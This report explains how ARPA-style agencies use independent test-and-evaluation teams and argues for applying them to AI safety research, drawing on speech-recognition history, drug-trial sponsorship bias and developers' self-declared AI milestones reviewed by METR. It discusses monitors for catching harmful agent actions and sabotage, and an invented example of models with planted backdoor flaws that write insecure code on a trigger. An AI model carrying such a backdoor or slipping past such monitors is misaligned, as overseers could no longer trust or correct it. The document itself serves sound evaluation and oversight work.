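# Independent test-and-evaluation teams for AI safety research

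## How ARPA-style programmes separate researchers from their judges

In some government research programmes, the agency that pays researchers to build a technology also pays a second group, the test-and-evaluation (T&E) team, to test it. The T&E team works out how to measure the technology, runs the tests and scores the results, and the agency uses the scores when it decides who gets more money. The best-known agencies that work this way are both American. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds speculative research for the military, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which is smaller and younger, does the same for the intelligence services. The arrangement is relevant to AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, because the companies that build those systems do much of the research and mostly report on it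 themselves.

### Who does what in a programme

Jason Matheny, who became IARPA's director in 2015, described the basic model in the Statecraft interview *How to Predict the Future* (2023). The agency hires a programme manager and gives them a budget and a good deal of freedom. The manager picks a problem that may well turn out to be too hard, then chooses several research groups, called performers, to work on it at the same time. The performers compete on the same measures, and most ARPA agencies have some disciplined way of ending funding, year by year, for teams that aren't succeeding.

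Catherine Marsh, a later director of IARPA, explained that the agency always funds more than one technical approach because any single one may fail, and that independent test laboratories measure each approach every six months or every year. In her example, the goal for an energy storage programme is a certain number of watt-hours per kilogram. If an approach can't reach it, the agency drops the approach, and nobody has to make an emotional decision. A goal like this, with a date attached, is a milestone. A programme runs in phases, each with its own milestones, and at a milestone the programme manager makes a go/no-go decision to continue, change or end a performer's funding.

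IARPA's *Our Program Managers* lists a manager's other duties as setting the objectives, developing the test criteria, and managing the technical, contractual and financial side. Managers stay three to five years, about the length of one programme. Before a programme starts, its manager has to answer the eight questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, devised them to make people say without jargon what they are trying to do, how others do it today, what is new, what it will cost and who cares. The eighth question is what mid-term and final "exams" will show success, so a manager has to think about the test before hiring the people who will take it.

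In the IARPA podcast episode *High-Risk/High-Payoff Part 1*, Rob Rahmer, who ran IARPA's analysis office, said managers usually start with the measures used in the published literature. They then talk to outside researchers and to the intelligence agencies that might adopt the technology, and add measures that matter to those users.

Rahmer also described ending his own programme, CAUSE, which tried to forecast cyberattacks. The evaluation depended on ground truth, meaning a reliable record of which attacks had really happened, and IARPA lost access to part of that record. Some of the scores were also below target. Rahmer thought the teams might have raised them, but without the data nobody could have told. He recommended to Matheny that IARPA stop, and it did. Rahmer was describing his own decision and may have presented it favourably, but his account still illustrates how much the arrangement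 depends on ground truth, since losing it can end a programme whatever the quality of the research.

Evaluation teams are independent of the performers but not of the programme manager, who thinks up the programme, pitches it to the agency, writes the criteria, hires the performers and directs the evaluation team. The manager has a career interest in the result. Rahmer mentioned constant fights with managers who wanted to keep something despite data against it. To check managers, IARPA's director reviews programmes every six months, and for part of the agency's history, office directors have also checked the quality of what managers report.

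This separation is expensive. Matheny said in Federal Times' *How IARPA predicts the unpredictable* (2015) that IARPA spent about a quarter of its budget on test and evaluation in every programme. He gave the same share in Nextgov's *IARPA Leader Rethinks How to Get the Biggest Bang for Research Funds* (2017), by which time the agency had hired a chief of testing and evaluation. Rahmer later put the share at between a quarter and a third. These are the agency's own round numbers, given without a breakdown.

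By Matheny's account, much of IARPA's money pays for tests against events that haven't happened yet. IARPA had teams forecast elections, conflicts and treaty signings, then checked the forecasts against what happened. A modeller can adjust a model until it fits past events, so a good fit proves little, but nobody can adjust a model to fit next month's election. At a breakfast for analysts, covered in Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review*, Matheny called these tests "independent third-party evaluations" and said that IARPA spent the most time on them. He also complained that about 70 percent of projects led to a successful transfer to an intelligence agency. He wanted 50 percent, because a higher rate suggested that IARPA was choosing easy problems.

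### What the evaluation team does

Michael Maxwell's *The Role of Test and Evaluation in Social and Behavioral Sciences* describes the test-and-evaluation team's work from the start of a programme to some time after its end. Maxwell worked at a University of Maryland language centre that had served on several of these teams, and he was arguing for a larger role for them, with a guaranteed place for centres like his own. His recommendations therefore call for some caution. His description of the work is more trustworthy, partly because he includes things that went badly.

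His best example is Babel, an IARPA programme that ended in 2016 and developed technology for searching recorded speech. IARPA wanted methods that would work in almost any language but could test them on only some, so the evaluators' first job was to choose the test languages. The programme manager asked Maxwell's centre to advise on 26 languages, and the centre looked for variety. It wanted languages with and without tones, some whose words barely change form and some with elaborate prefixes and suffixes, and a range of syntax and scripts. Babel used 25 of the 26. If the languages had all been closely related, good scores would have been weak evidence that the methods would work in the next language an analyst needed.

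The evaluation team next checks both the data performers train on and the data used to score them. In Babel, linguists on the evaluation team helped develop software to check the accuracy of speech transcripts. In MATERIAL, a programme on searching foreign-language documents with English queries, annotators wrote questions and answers about the documents. Their first attempts weren't consistent enough to use, so the evaluation team had to find new ways to get them to agree.

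**Normalising** means putting the data into one consistent format, which takes judgement. Pashto has official spelling rules, but writers use certain letters almost interchangeably, so evaluators often merge those letters into one. This removes noise but also discards information that might have mattered, so somebody who knows both the language and the programme's aims has to weigh the loss against the gain. A careless choice made before any performer submits anything could shift every score in the programme.

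The team then withholds the answers from the performers. In the simple version, performers get test material of the same kind as their training data, and the evaluators keep the annotations for grading. Some programmes test on a different kind of data altogether. In Mercury, an IARPA programme on forecasting political crises, disease outbreaks and attacks, performers trained their systems on intelligence signals, and the evaluators scored the forecasts against reports of real events. This kind of test is harder to game but also harder to run, because someone has to turn the reports into an accurate list of what happened and when. Maxwell wrote that the Mercury team was still improving how it did this.

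A performer can lose its place in a programme because of its scores, and Maxwell notes that the whole programme can be at stake. When the test data is the same kind as the training data, he relies on the earlier checking and normalising to keep the scores accurate and fair.

In many programmes, the evaluation team is also responsible for handing the results to users, in this case intelligence or military agencies. Maxwell thought machine learning made this step harder, because users hesitate to follow advice from a system that can't give reasons, and because a bias in the training data may show up only in a crisis. He suggested that evaluation teams run simulations to look for such biases, and pointed to DARPA's explainable-AI programme as related work. In the IARPA interview, Rahmer stressed that agencies don't want to pay to test a technology again, and that an evaluation team can tell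 them where it works and where it doesn't. When a whole system fails, the team may still know which components are worth keeping.

Babel fell short in analysing its results afterwards. Performance varied widely across the 25 languages, as everyone had expected, but nobody could find an obvious pattern. The features that had guided the choice of languages, such as the complexity of word forms, did not line up with the scores. An explanation would have let an agency predict the cost of adding a new language, but the programme had money for only very preliminary work on the question, which Maxwell calls a missed opportunity. Government Executive described Babel as able to adapt speech recognition to any language within a week. That claim and the uneven scores may both be accurate, but an agency that heard only the claim would not have known to ask which languages scored badly.

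Maxwell adds **keeping the data** to the list. He would pay the evaluation team to archive the test data and give it to other researchers, because good test data is expensive, programme managers soon move on, and the team already knows the material.

The teams that Maxwell knew had members from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, from one or more government laboratories, and from a university-affiliated research centre. Such a centre works for the government under a special relationship of trust. It can call on its university's academics, and some of its staff have security clearances. Organisations this close to the government can be barred from competing. IARPA's solicitation for its REASON programme barred bids from organisations whose position gives them access to privileged information or government equipment. It also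 required performers to build their software to a set interface so that the independent evaluators could plug it in and test it. The bar probably has several purposes, and one effect is that a university-affiliated research centre can't easily both compete in a programme and help judge it.

### Where the practice came from

Maxwell treats NIST's role as too obvious to describe. It is clearest in the speech-recognition tests of the 1980s, which began because earlier language research had lost its credibility and most of its funding.

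John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported on machine translation in 1966. The report's chapter *The Present State of Machine Translation* relied more on measurement than opinion. In one study, people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics texts were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The committee also printed passages from four systems of the time next to the output of a famous 1954 demonstration. The 1954 sentences read better, but the developers had run the machine on simple or selected text, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". A developer who chooses the test sentences can make a weak system look good without lying.

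The ALPAC report stopped most American work on machine translation. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the field lost substantial funding for about twenty years. Pierce criticised speech recognition in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, which Mark Liberman quotes at length in *Fred Jelinek*, his 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher. Pierce thought that the typical speech researcher built an elaborate system that failed in some obscure way and taught nobody anything, and he called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Some projects continued into the mid-1970s, after which DARPA funded no speech research of this kind for about ten years, according to Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*.

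In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, designed to answer Pierce's complaint. Every group worked on the same task, with the same training and test material and an automatic scoring method that they all knew in advance. Liberman traces this approach to Jelinek's group at IBM, which already compared its own algorithms this way. He says that DARPA's main motive at first was to persuade sceptics that the programme would avoid "glamour and deceit". Many researchers complained that the constant testing felt like going back to kindergarten. Cieri and colleagues report that a neutral party ran the evaluations, and that the groups had to explain their methods at regular workshops so that rivals could copy whatever worked.

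For speech, the neutral party was the National Bureau of Standards, which soon became NIST. David Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* describes the bureau's June 1988 test. The bureau picked 300 recorded sentences from 12 speakers that it had not used in earlier tests, and kept other sets for later years. Eight of the speakers also appeared in material that the teams might have trained on, so the researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers. The bureau wrote its own scoring program, borrowing from those of several teams, because the groups couldn't agree on what counted as a word. For example, one system output "San Diego" as two words where the reference text had one.

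Pallett was frank about mistakes, including the bureau's own. It had picked blocks of sentences that each speaker had recorded one after another, although people tend to read more carefully at the start of a session than towards the end. For a test in 1987 it had reused sentences that one system had got wrong, in order to show progress, but nobody finished the analysis. An outside researcher also found a flaw in the scoring program, which lined up a system's output with the correct sentence by looking for the match with the lowest total penalty. When the output was mostly wrong, the program counted missing words as if the system had confused them with others. In one simulation of a very poor recogniser, the true rate of missing words was 26.9 percent and the program reported 0.16 percent. The error was tiny for good systems, but an evaluation team's instruments need testing as much as the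 performers' systems do.

The tests gave the field numbers that outsiders could follow. In *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, Pallett, Garofolo and Fiscus used the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The lowest rate was 27 percent in a 1995 pilot study of radio programmes and 13.5 percent in NIST's 1998 test, which used both radio and television news. Because the recordings differed, the comparison is only rough. An IBM system had the best score in 1998, but NIST's significance tests found no significant difference between it and systems built in France and at Cambridge, which a ranking alone would not have shown.

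It is hard to say how much credit the separate judge deserves. Liberman argues that proof of gradual progress kept the money coming for decades without a big application, and that many small improvements added up to usable speech recognition and translation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, go further, saying that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. But Liberman and his co-authors worked at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which started in 1992 with DARPA money to supply data to programmes like these, and nobody ran a parallel speech programme without the tests. The history is good evidence that neutral scoring can bring sceptical funders back, but weaker evidence that it made the research better, since shared data, more money or faster computers could also explain the improvement.

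### How it differs from other kinds of checking

Peer reviewers read what the researchers chose to write, usually after the work is over, and rarely run anything themselves. Matheny sharply criticised using expert panels to award money, because the loudest or most senior person often gets their way. An evaluation team can test the performer's system against answers the performer hasn't seen, so it doesn't have to be persuaded by the performer's account.

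Public benchmarks are similar to ARPA evaluations, and Church and Hestness describe today's shared tasks and leaderboards as a result of Wayne's success. But anyone can download a public benchmark, tune a system on it, run it as often as they like and publish the best result. *SOTA-chasing*, an article on the pursuit of state-of-the-art scores, blames this pursuit on weak reviewing and a lack of leadership, and warns that it could lead to inflated claims and another collapse in confidence. In an ARPA programme, the evaluators decide what the test contains and when it takes place, and someone with a budget acts on the results.

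A compliance auditor checks whether an organisation met a rule or standard, usually one that somebody else has already written. A company could therefore pass an audit of its testing procedures with a technique that doesn't work. Evaluation teams often have to work out how to measure success themselves, because the programme is attempting something nobody has measured before.

Military operational testing is the practice most easily confused with ARPA-style test and evaluation, because the names are similar. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of weapons and equipment under realistic conditions before the military buys them in quantity. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, a nominee for director said that the office had begun with a focus on hardware and now had to adapt to software and data. Operational testers check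 whether soldiers can use a nearly finished product, while an ARPA evaluation team tests research that may never become a product and expects to report some failures. Success in an ARPA evaluation doesn't replace the later operational trial, as Rahmer acknowledged when he said that real operations bring different data and different needs.

### Interpretability and oversight research

Interpretability and oversight are two branches of AI safety research. Training a modern AI model adjusts a huge collection of numbers until the model does well at its tasks. Engineers don't write out its behaviour line by line, and nobody can simply read from the numbers what the model will do or why. Interpretability researchers try to find out, for example by looking for the internal pattern that corresponds to some concept and altering it to see whether the model's answers change. An interpretability claim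 is a claim that a method shows what is going on inside a model. Oversight researchers study how people can supervise AI systems when there is too much work to check easily or the work is too difficult. They might ask a second model to point out errors in the first one's work, or build a monitor that watches what a model does and raises an alarm. An oversight claim is a claim that people or monitoring systems can reliably judge or catch a model's bad behaviour.

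## What goes wrong when researchers grade their own progress

The people who develop an interpretability or oversight method usually also decide whether it works. Few of them lie about it, but testing a method takes dozens of small decisions, and a researcher who hopes for a good result can make each one honestly and still overestimate how well the method works.

### How honest researchers get inflated results

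Suppose a team builds a monitor for an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The team needs harmful actions to test the monitor on, so it writes some, naturally drawing on the harms it had in mind while building the monitor. A score of 90 percent may be accurate for those harms but far too high for harms the team didn't think of. The developers behind the 1954 translation demonstration did something similar when they ran their machine on simple or selected text.

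The team also decides when to stop. Say the monitor really catches 70 percent of harmful actions, and the team tests it on 50 fresh examples at a time. Luck alone will typically move the score six or seven points in either direction (the standard deviation is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 50, or about 6.5 points). Suppose the team makes a small change after each run, and none of the changes helps. If it stops after five runs and reports the best one, that score will be about 77 percent on average. Nobody on the team would call this cheating, since they looked for a bug when the score was low and saw no reason to look when it was high.

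Unreported failures have a similar effect on a larger scale. If a statistical test wrongly passes a useless method 5 percent of the time, a group that tries ten useless methods has a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a group that tries twenty has a 64 percent chance. If the group publishes only the one that passed and treats the others as pilot work, readers can't tell that the result is probably luck.

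Comparisons can also be unfair. A team that has spent a year on an interpretability tool may spend an afternoon on the simple alternative it compares the tool with, such as asking the model a lot of questions. The tool then does better mostly because the team put little effort into the questions.

The hardest problem to spot is a target whose meaning changes when the team is close to reaching it. A team promises that its monitor will catch 90 percent of harmful actions, and it catches 84 percent. Someone then points out that human reviewers disagreed about whether some of the test actions were harmful, and that without those actions the score is 91. That may be a good reason to leave them out, but the team would probably not have looked for it if the first score had been 93.

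An ARPA evaluation team takes most of these decisions away from the performers, who don't choose the test material or the date and can't leave out a bad score. This doesn't guarantee that the people running the test are neutral. In 1987 the National Bureau of Standards reused some sentences to show progress, though it had no system of its own in the test.

### The evidence from drug trials

The best measurements of this kind of bias come from medicine, where drug companies pay for many trials of their own products and other funders pay for similar trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, which is to collect trials of some class of drugs, divide them by who paid, and compare the results. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, reviewed 75 studies that used this method, which together compared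 more than 8,000 trials.

The Cochrane reviewers found that industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results for the drug's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Sponsored trials did about as well as the rest when the reviewers checked for standard faults in how trials are run, such as poor randomisation. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Checking a developer's methods may therefore not be enough to justify trusting its results, because most sponsored trials would pass that check. The difference probably comes from something else, perhaps which drug and dose the company chose for comparison, which outcomes it measured, or which trials it published.

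Company-funded trials may succeed more often partly because companies pay for large trials of drugs that have already done well in smaller ones. Comparing results between funders can't rule out this innocent explanation.

*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, which covers 192 trials of cholesterol-lowering statins, helps show where the bias gets in. All but three of the trials reported only surrogate outcomes, such as a change in cholesterol, rather than outcomes patients care about, such as avoiding a heart attack. Benchmark scores play much the same role in AI research. Of the 95 trials that declared industry funding, only 20 explained the sponsor's role, and in 19 of those the sponsor had taken part, for example by supplying the drug, analysing data or helping to write the paper.

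Researchers' conclusions can also fail to match their results. In the animal experiments covered by *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, researchers without industry money measured larger benefits. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies had conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. The numbers are small and chance could just about explain the difference in conclusions, but the pattern is a reason to read the data before the summary.

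It is harder to say how much separation is enough. Among 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor's product in about 92 percent of those funded only by industry and about 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The difference was smaller when the trials were grouped by who analysed the data. Results favoured the sponsor in 93 percent of trials with only industry analysts and 87 percent of the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. Handing a finished dataset to an outside statistician may achieve little if the sponsor has already designed the trial.

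### Milestones that AI developers declared for themselves

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern by that month. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had set the deadline the previous autumn.

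Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) says that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. It adds that the definition leaves a lot to judgement. Somebody has to decide whether a task was well defined, how much direction the human gave, and how long a skilled researcher would have needed. OpenAI's evidence doesn't settle these questions. One of its headline figures was 3.1 agent-workdays, which, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. That is compatible with the definition, which includes human direction,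 but a stricter judge could have concluded from the same figure that the intern wasn't ready.

OpenAI's motives were probably mixed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist published an essay at the same time calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A company has a reason to declare the milestone early if it wants investors or if it wants the public to take the danger seriously. An independent evaluator would help in both cases.

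Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an R&D Automation Index in the same month. By this measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Automatic rating is sensible when there is too much work for people to read, but here Claude is measuring how much Claude can do. If the models overrate work that looks like their own, the index will be too high, and repeating the ratings with the same models won't reveal the error. Outsiders could check a random sample by hand, which would take far less work than rating everything.

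Anthropic's August 2026 paper on automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that do safety research, reports success on all ten of the failures they targeted. This too is a developer's account of its own system. Before relying on it, a funder would want to know who picked the ten failures, who wrote the test for each, and whether anyone outside Anthropic had run the tests. A perfect score also doesn't show where the method stops working. It could mean the problems were easy, which is what Matheny worried a 70 percent success rate meant at IARPA.

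In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote those papers judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the judges rejected both results. The team repeated one case with another company's model and got a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard on someone else's answer to a question they have spent a year on. Still, these judges knew the problems well and had nothing to gain from passing the agents' work.

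### Anthropic's speed-up, by its own account and by METR's

Developers and outsiders rarely grade the same work. Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its own research are an exception, because the company invited METR to check them.

In a February 2026 risk report, one of a periodic series, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the argument in May and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's case depended substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see, and METR thought that a survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence.

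The next report, in August, came close to a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the rule in the company's safety policy as of July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects AI capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause, rather than growth in computing power or some other input. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by that point, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. The company therefore has a practical reason to prefer an estimate of 1.9 to one of 2.1, in addition to any concern about publicity.

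In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate for 1.97, but "less than two" leaves out the possibility that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold.

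In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It also judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to the Associated Press story in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic deserves some credit for writing a more candid version of the report and giving it to METR. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also thinks the company disclosed a good deal to the public that it could have kept quiet.

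METR released a larger study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of the company's staff. They didn't try the unreleased models themselves. Zvi quotes the main conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Most of the METR team, but not all, believed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

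The published part of the evidence is a trend in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR plotted the index for successive Claude models and compared the slope before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

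Brinsa explains that this interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. It also leaves out the uncertainty from METR's assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Different assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions fit the data about equally well. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and suspected that there was one large jump when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by a slope about 1.63 times the earlier one. He agreed that METR had ruled out a jump with no change in slope.

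The choice of baseline period also matters. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look bigger. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at twice the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, but METR's comparison uses the rate over one particular period. If an earlier period was faster, Anthropic could have doubled its pace by METR's measure and still be below its own threshold.

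The benchmarks also consist of tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani list this among METR's own caveats in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Naam gives it much more weight in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on the messy tasks researchers actually have. He had little data from Anthropic, so his argument casts doubt on what the 1.9 means but does not directly contradict it.

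Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The two figures aren't necessarily in conflict, though. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and hadn't seen the unredacted version, tries to connect them. AI capabilities improve through more computing power for training and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithmic progress sped up, it would have to triple for overall progress to double. She allows for a range of two to three times. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power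 for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to speed up four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so she raises the estimate to about ten. That is close to twelve, but she considers substantially higher or lower numbers plausible, so the match is weak support for the staff's estimates. Her reasoning does show why being 12 times as productive doesn't mean making 12 times the progress.

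The cause of Anthropic's speedup is less certain than its size. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent by METR's subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and the public can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

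In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought it already had. On 9 November, Anthropic said it didn't consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. A day later it filed an amended prospectus saying that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

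By Cotra's account, Anthropic's policy already counted progress that the company expects, so it would be unfair to say that Anthropic rewrote its rule. But a rule that covers expectations lets the company decide when its expectations are firm enough. Anthropic could probably have defended the same announcement in August, or put it off until the new year. This is a milder form of the changing target in the monitoring example, and it would have been easier to avoid if somebody had written down beforehand which index counts, which earlier period to compare it with, and who reads the result.

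METR reviewed Anthropic's figures, which is less than an ARPA evaluation team does. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, and its interpretation was noticeably less favourable to the company. But it worked with Anthropic's index and records, and Anthropic could refuse requests for data. Outsiders seldom get even that much access. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

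### Who judges progress in safety funding

Public funders of safety research could require a separate evaluator more easily than anyone could require one of a company, because funders write the contracts. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the closest parallel to DARPA. Its programme directors, like DARPA's programme managers, set the goals, choose the teams and direct the funding. Its Safeguarded AI programme initially planned to produce AI systems whose actions come with mathematical guarantees of safety.

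Under the plan, researchers write a mathematical model of part of the world, such as a power grid, and a precise statement of what counts as safe. An AI system proposes an action with a proof that the action stays safe in the model, and a separate program checks the proof. Anyone can run the checker and get the same answer, so it doesn't much matter who grades this step.

A proof covers only what is in the model, so if the model leaves out a kind of fault that real grids have, a valid proof gives no protection against it. Checking the model against a real grid is ordinary test-and-evaluation work. The team that built the model is badly placed to do it, for the same reason that the imaginary team was badly placed to write harmful actions for its own monitor. Deciding whether a team has made enough progress to keep its funding also requires human judgement, and at ARIA the programme director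 makes that decision. The director isn't grading their own research, but they devised the programme and want it to succeed. IARPA added further checks on its managers for this reason. The question of who should judge progress also arises for other public funding in the field, including the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

### When a separate judge isn't worth it

IARPA spends at least a quarter of its budget on test and evaluation, and it can spread the cost of one test over several competing teams. A grant that pays two researchers for a year can't spread the cost that way. Building a good hidden test might cost more than the research, and if only one group is working on the problem, nobody else will use the test afterwards.

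Independent review also takes time. METR's review of Anthropic's February report came out in May. Its verdict on the models of 15 July came nearly four months after that date, and by then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more. A company that stopped work until the verdict arrived would have lost most of the summer and autumn, while one that carried on would have received a verdict on models it had already replaced. The delays may get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so evaluators will have to keep rebuilding their tests.

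A stronger objection applies to exploratory work. Early interpretability research often means looking around inside a model to find out what there is to measure. If a funder sets a milestone at that stage, it will probably pick whatever is easy to count, and the researchers will sensibly work on that. A separate evaluation team would then score the wrong thing accurately. Wayne's speech programme worked partly because everyone already knew what a correct transcript was. Interpretability researchers don't yet have a comparable standard for judging, for example, a claim to have found where a model represents honesty.

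Small or early projects can use cheaper precautions. Researchers can write down the test, the baseline and the threshold before they start, and report every run. They can also ask a rival group to supply the test cases, which the monitoring team did not do, or have outsiders check a random sample of the grades. These precautions won't stop someone determined to cheat, but most of the distortion isn't deliberate.

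The expense of a full evaluation team is easier to justify when someone will act on the result, for example by releasing a model, ending a project or relying on a monitor to catch sabotage, and when the people claiming success would lose something by being wrong. OpenAI's research intern and Anthropic's threshold meet both conditions, but a two-person study of one layer of a small model doesn't. If that study later leads to a tool that a developer wants to rely on, a funder can pay for a separate test then.

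## Running an evaluation from claim to verdict

IARPA's *Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR) Program* (2020) is the call for proposals for a four-year programme on recognising people in video shot from drones or from up to a kilometre away. It sets out the targets, test data and timetable, but as a plan it doesn't include the results.

NIST is the best source on that side of the work. Its staff spent six years as the evaluation team for two DARPA programmes (Schlenoff, Weiss and Steves, 2010, *Lessons Learned in Evaluating DARPA Advanced Military Technologies*). ASSIST developed sensors that soldiers wear to record what happens on a mission, and TRANSTAC developed portable translators for soldiers and civilians who don't share a language.

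NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has published a best-practice guide for outside evaluators of AI. The guide covers running existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do, but a funder checking an interpretability or oversight claim will usually have to build a new test.

In this invented example, a funder pays five teams to build tools that detect planted flaws, which are defects deliberately trained into a model so that the evaluators know the right answer. A flawed model might write insecure code whenever the user mentions a certain company. Each team claims that its tool finds the flaw in 80 percent of flawed models. The teams' scores are also invented, but the probabilities are correct for those scores.

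### Write a claim that can fail

If a team claims that its tool "reveals hidden problems in AI models", no test can prove the claim wrong, because anything odd the tool finds will count in its favour. The evaluation team and the programme manager have to replace this with a claim that a test could contradict. In the example, they settle on the claim that the tool, given a model below a certain size and a day of computing time, labels the model "flawed" or "clean" without help from the tool's inventors, and correctly labels at least 80 percent of models with a planted flaw.

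Most of the work is in specifying the test conditions. For BRIAR's first phase, IARPA wanted systems to recognise people at distances of 100 to 500 metres or from camera angles of 20 to 30 degrees. The second phase extended this to a kilometre or 50 degrees, and the third combined long distances with steep angles. IARPA left snow, fog and heavy rain out of the evaluation team's recordings. It also required software that runs without an expert operator during the test, although people could help to train it. If the inventor has to adjust a system for each test case, nobody can tell how much of the score is due to those adjustments.

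Performers should see everything at this stage. IARPA published its targets two months before the first proposals were due, so a team that thought them unreasonable could decide not to apply.

### Decide how many models the test needs

IARPA chose its BRIAR targets because they were difficult but achievable, the agencies would find them useful, and the planned test data was large enough to measure them. The last reason is easy to overlook.

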